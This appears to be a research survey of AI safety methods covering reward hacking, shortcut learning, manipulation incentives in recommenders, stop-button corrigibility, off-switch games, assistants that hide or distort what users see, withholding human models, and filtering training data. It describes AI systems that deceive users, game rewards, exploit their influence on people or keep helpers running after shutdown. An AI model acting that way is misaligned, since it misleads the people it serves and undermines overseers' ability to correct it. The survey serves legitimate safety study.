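The reward may come from a trained network. To train a language model on human preferences, developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. It may learn to produce responses that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. This can happen because the reward model has learned to give higher scores for an irrelevant feature, such as length.

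Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, put a variational bottleneck inside the reward model. Their method, InfoRM, turns each response x into a summary S and calculates a reward from the summary. For each pair of responses, training maximises

log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) − β·Σ KL(p(S|x) ‖ q(S)).

The logistic function σ converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability, so the first term increases as the reward model scores the preferred response further above the rejected one. The second term adds up the information penalty for both responses. The language model still sees everything it saw before, but its objective changes because the reward now depends on less information.

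The earlier version of the work, *InfoRM* (2024), used simulations in which a second reward model replaced human judgement. InfoRM remained stable even when some preference labels were wrong. In the later experiments, GPT-4 compared responses from language models trained with different reward models. On prompts about helpfulness, Llama2-7B trained with InfoRM won 59% of comparisons against a version trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 14%. On prompts about harmlessness, it won 64% and lost 8%.

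The usual remedy for reward hacking is a tougher comparison. It keeps the ordinary reward model but penalises the language model for drifting from its starting behaviour. InfoRM alone was clearly better than this remedy on helpfulness. On harmlessness, it lost more often than it won with two of the four language models, by 38% to 30% with Qwen2.5 and by 27% to 25% with Llama3. Miao and colleagues then added their own penalty for responses whose summaries are far from those of the starting model's responses. With this penalty, InfoRM won 34% of the harmlessness comparisons with Qwen2.5 and lost 27%.

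A bottleneck can remove only information that does not help predict the labels. If the people who compared the responses tended to choose longer ones, length helps predict their choices, so training favors a reward model that keeps this information. Using GPT-4 as a judge might not expose the problem, because GPT-4 could also prefer longer responses. Miao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to identify the responses that counted as reward hacking.

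### Why compression may keep the wrong feature

Suppose every cross in training is red, every ring is blue, and the target is whether an object is a cross. Storing either the colour or the shape takes one bit, and storing both takes no more, because each determines the other. All three summaries predict the target perfectly, so all three are optimal under the information bottleneck. But a network that keeps only the colour will treat a blue cross as a ring.

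If the misleading feature is the better predictor, the information bottleneck makes the agent more likely to rely on it. In Pong, a penalty on information could lead an agent to track the opponent's steady paddle and ignore the flickering ball.

When two features predict the target equally well, which one a network relies on depends on how easily it learns each. Mutual information does not measure this ease, since it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the target from how easily a model can extract it. In that paper, nonlinear networks were more biased towards shortcuts than linear ones, and depth increased the bias. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), small networks were trained on images of handwritten digits next to a coloured band, where either the digit or the colour was enough to give the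 right answer. Networks with a bias towards simple functions relied on the colour. The maze agents mostly relied on shape, so no feature seems to be easy for every network and every kind of image.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for one small case, a two-layer network that has to learn an "exclusive or" rule, which holds when exactly one of two conditions is true. The data also contain a simpler feature that correlates with the answer. When this correlation is as strong as possible, the simpler feature competes with the true rule during training and eventually suppresses it.

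In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that training language models on whether their final answers are correct favours shortcuts over proper reasoning. But they assume most of this conclusion by supposing that a shortcut predicts the reward so well that proper reasoning adds nothing to the prediction, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn.

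Their second result, which is more useful to a designer, is that a model relying on the shortcut has an average error on new problems of at least (1 − η)·δ, where η is the share of problem types for which the shortcut works and δ is the lowest average error on the others. This bound does not depend on the number of training examples. If the shortcut works for 90% of problem types, the error is at least a tenth of δ, however many more examples of the same kind are added. Chen and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the shortcut fails, or rewarding each correct step of the reasoning as well as the answer.

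The same difficulty affects imitation. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies the information bottleneck to robots that learn by copying, and derives an upper limit on their generalisation error that falls as the summary keeps less information about the input. Such guarantees usually concern new data from the same source. A driving program that relied only on the dashboard light would keep at most one bit from each image and would predict the human driver's braking very well in further recordings, but it would still fail on the road.

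Developers can remove a misleading feature from training only if they know which feature it is, whether a paddle on a screen or a topic in a language model's training text. Removing it may not be enough if the agent can rely instead on another input that closely correlates with it.

### Changing the training situations instead

Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep the agent's inputs the same and change the mazes it trains in. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, the best possible score in each maze is 1, and training stops when the agent's average is within 0.02 of the best possible average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop without correcting it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal if the situations that distinguish the right and wrong goals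 are rarer than the error that training tolerates.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose instead to minimise the agent's greatest expected regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible score in whichever mazes are worst for it. Another program, called the adversary, looks for mazes where the shortfall is large. Against a mouse that always goes to the corner, it would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the average shortfall could rise from 0.01 to as much as 1. They prove that an agent which comes close to minimising its greatest regret will also come close to the best possible score under the true goal, in any mix of the available mazes. The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the wrong goal might be.

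In the experiments, agents trained on randomly chosen mazes learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the mazes. The regret-based methods all succeeded when it was away from the corner in only 1%. The most flexible of these methods, when it could calculate the best possible score exactly, succeeded at every proportion tested above zero, down to one maze in 100,000.

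Without that exact calculation, the method did worse than training on random mazes in a more complicated task with keys and chests, where the adversary chose mazes using a poor estimate of the best score. The adversary can also select only from existing mazes, so when the cheese was in the corner of every training maze, the method worked only if the adversary could edit mazes to move the cheese. Someone still has to supply a correct reward for the new mazes.

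Where designers can create such situations, changing them can correct mistakes that no filter could. In another task, the cheese usually sits on a dish during training, so the mouse may learn to look for dishes. A designer who suspected this could remove the dish from the mouse's view. The corner is harder to hide, because a mouse that cannot tell where it is in the maze will also have trouble reaching the cheese.

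## How observations give an agent reasons to influence what it observes

Much of what an agent observes can change in response to its actions, unlike the cheese in a simulated maze, which stays where it is whatever the mouse does. For example, a program that recommends posts learns about its users from their clicks, and the posts it shows can change what those users like to click on. It can get more clicks by showing people what they already like or by shifting their tastes toward posts that are easier to provide. Hiding the users from the program does not necessarily prevent manipulation, because the program can gain from changing people's opinions even if it cannot see those opinions.

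### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows, where an arrow means one thing affects another. One node is the agent's decision, another is its utility, and the rest are features of the world. An arrow into the decision means the agent observes that feature before deciding. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use the arrows to work out what an optimal agent could have reason to learn, respond to or influence.

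A feature has value of information if the agent could expect a higher utility by observing it before deciding. The test is to add an arrow from the feature to the decision and check whether the feature could still provide any information about the utility to someone who already knew the decision and the agent's other observations. If it couldn't, observing it can't raise the agent's expected utility.

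A feature has a response incentive if changing it would, in at least some circumstances, change the decision of every optimal agent. A feature can have one if the diagram still contains a path of arrows from the feature to the decision after the arrows from useless observations are removed.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a feature X when its decision can affect its utility through X. Let U be the utility under an optimal decision, and let U_{X_d} be the utility if X alone took the value that some other decision d would have given it. The agent has the incentive if the expected values of U and U_{X_d} differ. This is possible when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility.

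Everitt and colleagues prove that if a diagram fails one of these tests, no decision problem with those arrows produces the incentive, and if it passes, at least one does. No test based on the arrows alone could be more precise. The tests don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they cover only a single decision, although that decision may be the choice of a whole policy.

The test for an instrumental control incentive does not depend on the arrows into the decision, which represent what the agent observes. Removing one of those arrows therefore cannot rule out the incentive.

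### A recommender that sees clicks

This example is slightly adapted from *Agent Incentives*. A recommender sees a user's past clicks, which depend on the user's original opinions, and then chooses posts to show them. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the user's new clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions. The recommender earns a reward for each new click. A designer might hide the past clicks from the recommender. Alternatively, the designer might leave them visible and use them to build a separate model that predicts what the user would have clicked if their opinions hadn't changed. The designer would then reward the recommender for the predicted clicks instead of the real ones.

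| | Original design | Past clicks hidden | Reward for predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information in the original opinions | Yes | Yes | None beyond the past clicks |
| Response incentive on the original opinions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose half the users like sport and half like cooking. They click on 70% of posts about their own subject and 10% of posts about the other. Inflammatory posts make everyone angry, and angry users click on 60% of them. A recommender that sees each user's past clicks shows them their own subject and gets clicks on 70% of its posts. If it can't tell the users apart, showing everyone sport gets clicks on only 40%, so hiding the users' tastes makes its best strategy to manipulate them by making everyone angry.

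Changing the reward has the opposite effect. If users who are not yet angry would click on only 20% of inflammatory posts, the recommender can earn no more than that from those posts. It then prefers sport and cooking whether or not it sees the past clicks. However, the predictions have to describe the original user. If the model learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions would include the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict clicks on posts that users see individually.

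Hiding an observation is appropriate when the concern is what the agent responds to. In another of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade, so an accurate predictor responds indirectly to race. Hiding the school removes that response. But race now has value of information, so the predictor would use it if it became available, perhaps through an unexpected proxy among the remaining inputs.

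An agent without an instrumental control incentive may still change people's opinions as a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman raised this objection in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). It is most serious when the opinions and the reward are statistically related. For example, the posts that best match someone's present views might also radicalise them. A recommender rewarded for matching those views would then radicalise people without gaining anything from doing so.

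### Rewards that leave out the agent's influence

A forecaster can also influence what it is trying to predict. If investors trust a program's forecast that a share price will rise to 110, their buying may raise it to 110. A program rewarded for accuracy then has reason to choose whichever forecast is most self-fulfilling.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to avoid this. After the program answers, a random device occasionally seals the answer so that nobody reads it until the outcome is known. The program's reward depends on accuracy only when the answer is sealed, and otherwise is the same whatever the answer was. The program therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Even with complete information about investors, it gains nothing by influencing them. However, the forecast may be wrong once people act on it, and the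 method works only for questions whose answers someone can later check. If the device seals one answer in a hundred, the program also learns from only that one.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this kind of design. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Their agent receives credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. The designer scores an action by the utility it would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action. The default might come from a trusted policy or from a rule for how the delicate part usually changes. The simplest choice is to assume that the delicate part does not change.

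One example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent scored as though the person were still on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent notices and takes the short path.

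Blinding the ordinary agent would not have protected the person, because pushing and then taking the short path earns 10 points wherever the person starts. The agent can follow that plan without observing the person's position.

The calculation requires a causal diagram of the situation and a way to work out what would have happened under the default action. Experiments alone generally cannot establish this for effects that unfold over several steps, though a simulation can. The designer also has to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral question. The method removes only the motive for interference, so it is safe only if the delicate part is unlikely to be harmed by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and consider it hard to prove.

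### Learners that could not see their own influence

Early experiments showed that an agent can learn to exploit its influence without observing anything. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave simple agents a repeated choice between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lost half a point immediately and gained one point in the next round. The agents received no observations, and their learning rule used only the current reward, so they should have learned to defect.

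With ordinary training, agents that ignored the future almost always learned not to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still ignored the future, but selection favoured those that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

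Cooperation also arose without selection. Q-learning, another learning method, produced lasting cooperation in three of five runs without a population, even though it too was set to ignore future rewards. An agent that cooperates now has usually also cooperated in the previous round, which raises its current reward. Q-learning can wrongly attribute that higher reward to cooperating now.

The same paper simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so it would not benefit from changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple games but did not work well for the recommender.

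Farquhar and colleagues later repeated the recommender simulation with path-specific scores, treating users' preferences as delicate. Preferences still drifted, but more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat, because the simulated users always grew to like what they saw. Moving the learners between environments slowed the drift at first and increased it later.

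These were toy simulations, and their designers had built the drift into them. More recent evidence comes from language models. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) cites two sets of experiments from 2024, by Williams and others and by Wen and others, in which language models learned to mislead people from training on human feedback.

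### Treating what people say as independent evidence

An agent that takes instructions has to observe people, so its designer cannot simply hide people from it. *Stop button* (2021), a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a reward that would make an agent respect people's wish to shut it down without giving it a reason to change that wish. The designer trains the agent in two kinds of imagined scenario. In one, people will want to stop the agent whatever it does, and B_s measures whether it shuts down. In the other, nobody will want to stop it, and V_f measures how well it does its ordinary task. The agent's total score is B_s + V_f.

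The agent cannot gain by manipulating people, because in training their wishes never depend on what it does. It has to watch them to find out which scenario it is in, and it treats what they say and do as independent evidence, so it has more reason to observe them. According to the post, such an agent might build an elaborate system to monitor whether anyone wants to press the button. It might also set up helpers that keep working after it has stopped.

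A follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), explains why the approach may fail for richer instructions. "Corrigibility" means willingness to accept correction. The post's example is an agent that orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, the designer secretly picks a food, people spontaneously talk about wanting it, and the agent earns a reward if they get it. Since these remarks are the agent's only evidence of the designer's choice, it learns to respect them.

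At a real meetup, people react to the agent. For example, it suggests a dish, and someone objects to how the meat was produced. One such objection could be a coincidence, but a series of them shows that people are responding to its suggestions. Their remarks then no longer look like evidence of a secret choice made in advance, so the agent loses its only reason to respect them.

Training does little to prevent this. Suppose that in training, one remark in ten directly follows a relevant suggestion by chance. Five in a row would happen once in 100,000 times, so an agent that stopped listening after five would lose almost nothing. But if people at the real meetup always speak up right after a suggestion, the agent would stop listening after five objections.

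A stop button may avoid this problem because it needs only one bit of information. If the agent shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to, even if that person then has second thoughts, it receives very little evidence that people are reacting to it. An agent that needs continuous feedback keeps receiving such evidence. It also has to predict people's behaviour to serve them well, which helps it recognise their reactions. Another approach would be to keep knowledge of people out of the agent, but this would hardly suit an agent that plans meetups. The post offers no experimental evidence for its argument and reports no solution that seems likely to work on a larger scale.

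### When the assistant and the person know different things

Even an agent with the same objective as its user may have reason to avoid being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person is rational and knows everything relevant, the robot does best to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where each party knows something the other doesn't.

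In the main example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code gains 3 points on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. Modern code loses 5 on version 1.0 and gains 5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best choice is to approve only on version 2.0, which averages 1 point. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run legacy code immediately and wait only when the code is modern, which averages 1.75.

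If the assistant knows nothing useful that the person doesn't, it can always wait without any loss. But giving an assistant less information does not always make it wait more often. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an assistant can try to fix the bugs in a program. The program is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs, and the programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. Fixing few, some or many bugs gains 2, 3 or 4 points respectively if the programmer is a novice, and −4, −1 or 2 points if the programmer is an expert.

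An assistant that can distinguish between few, some and many bugs acts alone only when there are many, since fixing them then helps everyone. Otherwise it waits, and novices approve while experts refuse. If a filter prevents it from distinguishing "some" from "many", it does best to act alone in both cases and wait only when there are few bugs. The filter reduces how often it waits from two thirds of the time to one third, and lowers the average result from 1.83 points to 1.67.

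Limited communication can have a similar effect. In the following game, an assistant knows which of three patches it has, and a person knows which of four computers they are using. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Computer 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Computer 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Computer 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

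If the assistant cannot send any messages, it does best to wait every time. The person then approves only on computer 4, and the average is 5 points. If the assistant can send a one-bit message, it does best to use the message to distinguish patches 1 and 2 and to install patch 3 without asking. This averages 6.58 points, compared with 6.5 for always waiting. If it can name any of the three patches, always waiting is best again and averages 6.92. The game adapts one from the same full version but changes the payoffs. With the original payoffs, always waiting ties for best when the assistant has one bit.

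Garber and colleagues prove that better information or communication never lowers the best average result in these games. But it can change which plans are possible, and the best new plan may involve more or less waiting. The proofs assume perfect play in a single round where asking carries no penalty, and how often such cases arise in practice is still unknown. Acting without asking is better only if the payoffs include everything the person cares about.

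### An assistant that hides things from its user

Emmons and colleagues prove that an ideal assistant with the same objective as its user must sometimes interfere with what the user sees. Suppose a user asks a computer for the available versions of a piece of software, and only one of the four listed works with the other programs on the machine. The assistant knows which one works, but the user doesn't, and the assistant can influence the choice only by removing entries from the list. If it leaves the list alone, the user has a one in four chance of choosing correctly, so the assistant does best to hide the three versions that won't work.

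This is consistent with the theorem that free information cannot hurt a rational agent. Removing an entry does, by itself, give the user less information. But a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer that a version on the list is compatible, which the complete list did not reveal. Emmons and colleagues therefore judge interference by the assistant's whole policy, not by individual actions. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this sense, and that the assistant never needs to hide anything if it has no private information, or if it can tell the user everything it knows and the user understands.

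Hiding information can also help a user who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better. In the paper's model of human error, people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. Users with the manual earn an average of 3.86 points. Users with the summary expect the better setting to be worth 4 points, and they earn an average of 3.93.

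In simulations with five products, each product's value was the sum of two parts. A fallible user saw the first part for every product that the assistant did not hide. The assistant saw the second part for anywhere from none to all five of the products. When it had no private information, hiding products only made the results worse. As it knew more, the best number of products to hide rose, up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the user knew about it. If the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide all but one product, which amounted to choosing for the user.

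An assistant may distort what a person sees to improve its own observations. Suppose it will later choose computers for a user and needs to know whether they prefer machines built around ordinary processors or graphics chips. The user is now choosing between two machines with ordinary processors, so the assistant would learn nothing about this preference from their choice. If it makes one of them look like a graphics machine, it can learn the preference from what the user picks. When the user simply picks whatever looks best, this deception is the assistant's best strategy, even though it wants exactly what the user wants. If the user can state the preference directly, the assistant has no need to deceive them.

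## Withholding knowledge of people and of AI during training

An assistant that deceives its user has to predict how the user will react. If it knew nothing about how people think, it would have trouble planning the deception, even with a motive. Some researchers have therefore suggested keeping this knowledge out of AI systems. To do that, a designer has to control the training data, because almost everything people write contains information about people.

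### The case for systems without human models

A human model is an agent's internal representation of how people think, judge or react. Most proposals for safe AI rely on one because the system learns what people want from their choices, ratings or instructions. Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into designs that don't use human models. They worry that a system that learns from people's approval will learn what looks good to people, which may differ from what those people would want if they knew more or had longer to think.

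The main example is an advanced AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its makers are not sure it is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system has no other way to impress its reviewers. If it also knows how the reviewers judge designs, it may have found a bad design that they will like.

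Suppose 20 of 100 designs are good and the reviewers approve all 20. If they also approve 4 of the 80 bad designs, 83% of the approved designs are good. If the system has fitted the bad designs to the reviewers' tastes and they approve 40 of them, only 33% are good. Approval is then much weaker evidence that a design is good, even if the reviewers are just as careful.

Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits. They argue that a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgement meant to check them. They compare the system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. Removing the human model does not fully restore independence. Engineers who reject a flawed design will change the system and try again, and after enough attempts they may arrive at a system whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant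 expect this effect to be weaker than that of a human model, because it occurs only when the engineers revise the system, not every time the system searches for a design.

They also expect bugs to do less harm in a system that knows little about people. If a programmer reverses the sign of the objective, a system built to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, whereas a system whose objective describes what people value will pursue what they most want to avoid. A system that predicts people accurately to serve them needs only a small change to start manipulating them. Outsiders could also exploit an accurate record of human values by threatening whatever the system's objective favors.

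These arguments are about what a system can do and how badly it can go wrong. Withholding knowledge does not remove the system's incentive to manipulate. The recommender that could not tell its users apart still did best by making them all angry, and the simple agents in Krueger and colleagues' experiments learned to exploit their own influence without observing anything. A system with no model of humans could likewise find a manipulative strategy by trial and error if its reward favoured one.

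### Objections

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is unclear how to put such a system to good use. People find it hard to write down exactly what they want, and a machine that understands them can fill in what they left out. Specifying the desired behaviour takes a lot of information, since each bit only halves the possibilities. A system is less useful without that information, but a system that has most of it already knows a great deal about people.

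Tasks also contain information about people. The designer of a transit system needs to know when passengers travel and how far they will walk. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its author.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objects that avoiding human models would rule out an important safeguard. People may want to check a system's reasoning as well as its output, and to correct that reasoning during training. But the system will learn about people from this oversight, including what its overseers notice and approve of. Garrabrant answers that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks, and that researchers have neglected the first. Shah thinks a safe route with very little human modelling is much less likely to exist, although he would like AI to be directed more towards physics and engineering than sales and marketing.

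Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. The leading developers have since built their systems on human text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares language models with people in psychological experiments. It finds that post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes the models behave less like people, and that the gap is wider in newer generations. One suggested reason is that the original text predictors pick up human biases, which training for correct reasoning then overwrites. However, a model can behave less like a person without knowing less about people, just as a chess teacher can predict a beginner's mistakes without making them.

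Persuasion experiments suggest that current models already have extensive knowledge of people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Covert influence seems harder. In an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), eight weeks of hidden argument by a chatbot moved opinions by about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21 points. Even so, it is too late to keep knowledge of people out of the systems that most people use. It could still be withheld from systems that learn from something other than human text, such as simulated physics.

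### Hiding the judges so that a model answers honestly

*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) considers a narrower proposal for getting honest answers, which is to hide only what a model would need to predict the people who judge it. Suppose people train a model by rewarding the answers they believe are correct. The model could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to give whatever answer the judges would give, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. The two policies differ when the model knows more than the judges. If the contents of a parcel are broken but the box looks fine, an honest model reports the damage, while a model following the instrumental policy reports that all is well and earns the reward.

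Here too, training may fail to distinguish two goals, and the worry is that the instrumental policy is easier to learn than honesty. If the model knew nothing about people, it could not easily predict its judges, and honesty might become easier to learn.

Christiano considers two ways the model could still end up predicting the judges. First, it might reuse knowledge of people that it acquired for some other purpose. Hiding all information about people would prevent this, but he thinks some will inevitably leak, because anything people have made contains clues about how they reason and which concepts they find natural. Second, these clues could lead training to favour a policy of predicting the judges, or something between that and an honest policy, since an honest policy may have no use for them.

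The model might also learn to translate its own picture of the world into the judges' picture, working out what they believe from what they can observe and answering accordingly. Hiding information does not prevent this, because the answers used in training already show what the judges believe. After enough examples in which an undamaged box leads to the answer "intact", the model can infer the rule.

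Christiano objects more broadly that the method amounts to "security through obscurity", a computer-security term for a system that is safe only while attackers don't know how it works. The facts about people stay the same while the models that might discover them become more sophisticated. He would be more comfortable with a training process that included other machine-learning systems, because the complexity of that process could grow with the model's abilities. He compares this to keeping a key secret rather than hiding how the lock works.

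Hiding information about people defeats the particular arguments he gave for why honest answers are hard to obtain, and he might return to the idea if other approaches failed. For now, he strongly prefers methods that would work even if the model understood people and its own training well.

It would also be hard to check that the hiding had worked. A comment under Christiano's post describes training a second program to extract the forbidden facts from the model's internal states, while training the model to make that program fail. If the forbidden fact is a password, a designer can choose a new random one each time and see whether the second program does better than guessing. A designer can't do the same with human nature, because nobody can repeat the training in a world where people are different. The second program might therefore succeed because it already knows about people, or fail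 because the model has disguised what it knows.

### Removing hazardous knowledge from training text

Developers have had more success with narrower subjects. *Deep Ignorance* trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Each model processed 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The stronger version of the filter deleted every document that contained at least two blocked terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weaker version used a classifier to check such documents in the final stage and deleted only about 5% of the documents there. Other text replaced the deleted documents, so all the models trained on the same amount of text. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation.

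The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

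The filtered models were also hard to retrain. When the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, the models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the original training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

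However, the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Removing a fact from the training text does not prevent a model from reading it later, so withholding the fact also requires limiting what the model can look up when it runs. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences held up against further training and a helpful passage together. Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, has since warned companies in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* against treating filtering as a robust solution. He expects that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models become more capable.

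In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. This lowered the model's score on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed a third of that margin. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose.

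Chen and colleagues had trouble deciding which documents were hazardous. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large language model that followed written instructions. But when they added it as a second check on real training text, the model they trained scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than it would have with no filter. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones, and that a short set of instructions could not capture what makes a document harmful.

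Outsiders know little about how companies filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complains that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

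In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot gave figures for a much larger system, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. The company reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks while trying to preserve general programming skill, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). A version without these measures scored 90.5% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the released version scored 81%, so the measures doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The released version was still far better at hacking than the previous Kimi model, which had scored only 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

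A likely reason for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is that hacking depends heavily on general programming. A fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a small model that never reads them has little chance of working it out. But a model that understands how software works can find many software flaws by reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

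All these tests measure what a model knows or can do. A model that cannot answer a question about a dangerous virus may be just as willing as an unfiltered model to help someone who asks. *Deep Ignorance* draws this distinction because other groups had removed toxic text from training data and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to talk into bad behaviour. It suggests that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents. A tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge, and a model may even need to see examples of it to learn to avoid it.

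### Training text about AI

The internet contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from films to safety research. A language model trained on these descriptions and then told that it is an AI may behave like the systems described. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on datasets that differed in their coverage of AI.

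For one model, they removed nearly everything about AI from the training text. Their filter deleted any document containing certain terms, such as the name of an AI company or a fictional robot, and any that mentioned an intelligent machine or similar being alongside a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". This removed about 9% of the text, including many articles on software, biology and military affairs, so the filtered model differed in more than its knowledge of AI. For other models, they kept the original text and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly when the stakes are high.

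They then gave each model thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action, the one a system might take to pursue its own goals against its developers' wishes. The last column gives the results after post-training, which included general conversations and some safety examples.

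| Text about AI in training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 35% |
| Removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good examples added only at the end | 1% | 15% |
| Removed, then good examples added throughout | 4% | 16% |

Adding good examples while keeping the ordinary text about AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, whereas only removing that text reduced them to 31%. After post-training, the advantage from removal shrank from 14 percentage points to 4. It was between 6 and 10 points when the model also received an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant". Models trained with good examples kept most of their advantage after post-training, and removing the other text about AI then made little difference.

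Some of the apparent benefit of removal may come from the form of the test. Random answers would be misaligned half the time, and the unfiltered model's score was close to that. This model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position. Tice and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so that tendency would push the score towards 50%, whichever action the model would otherwise choose.

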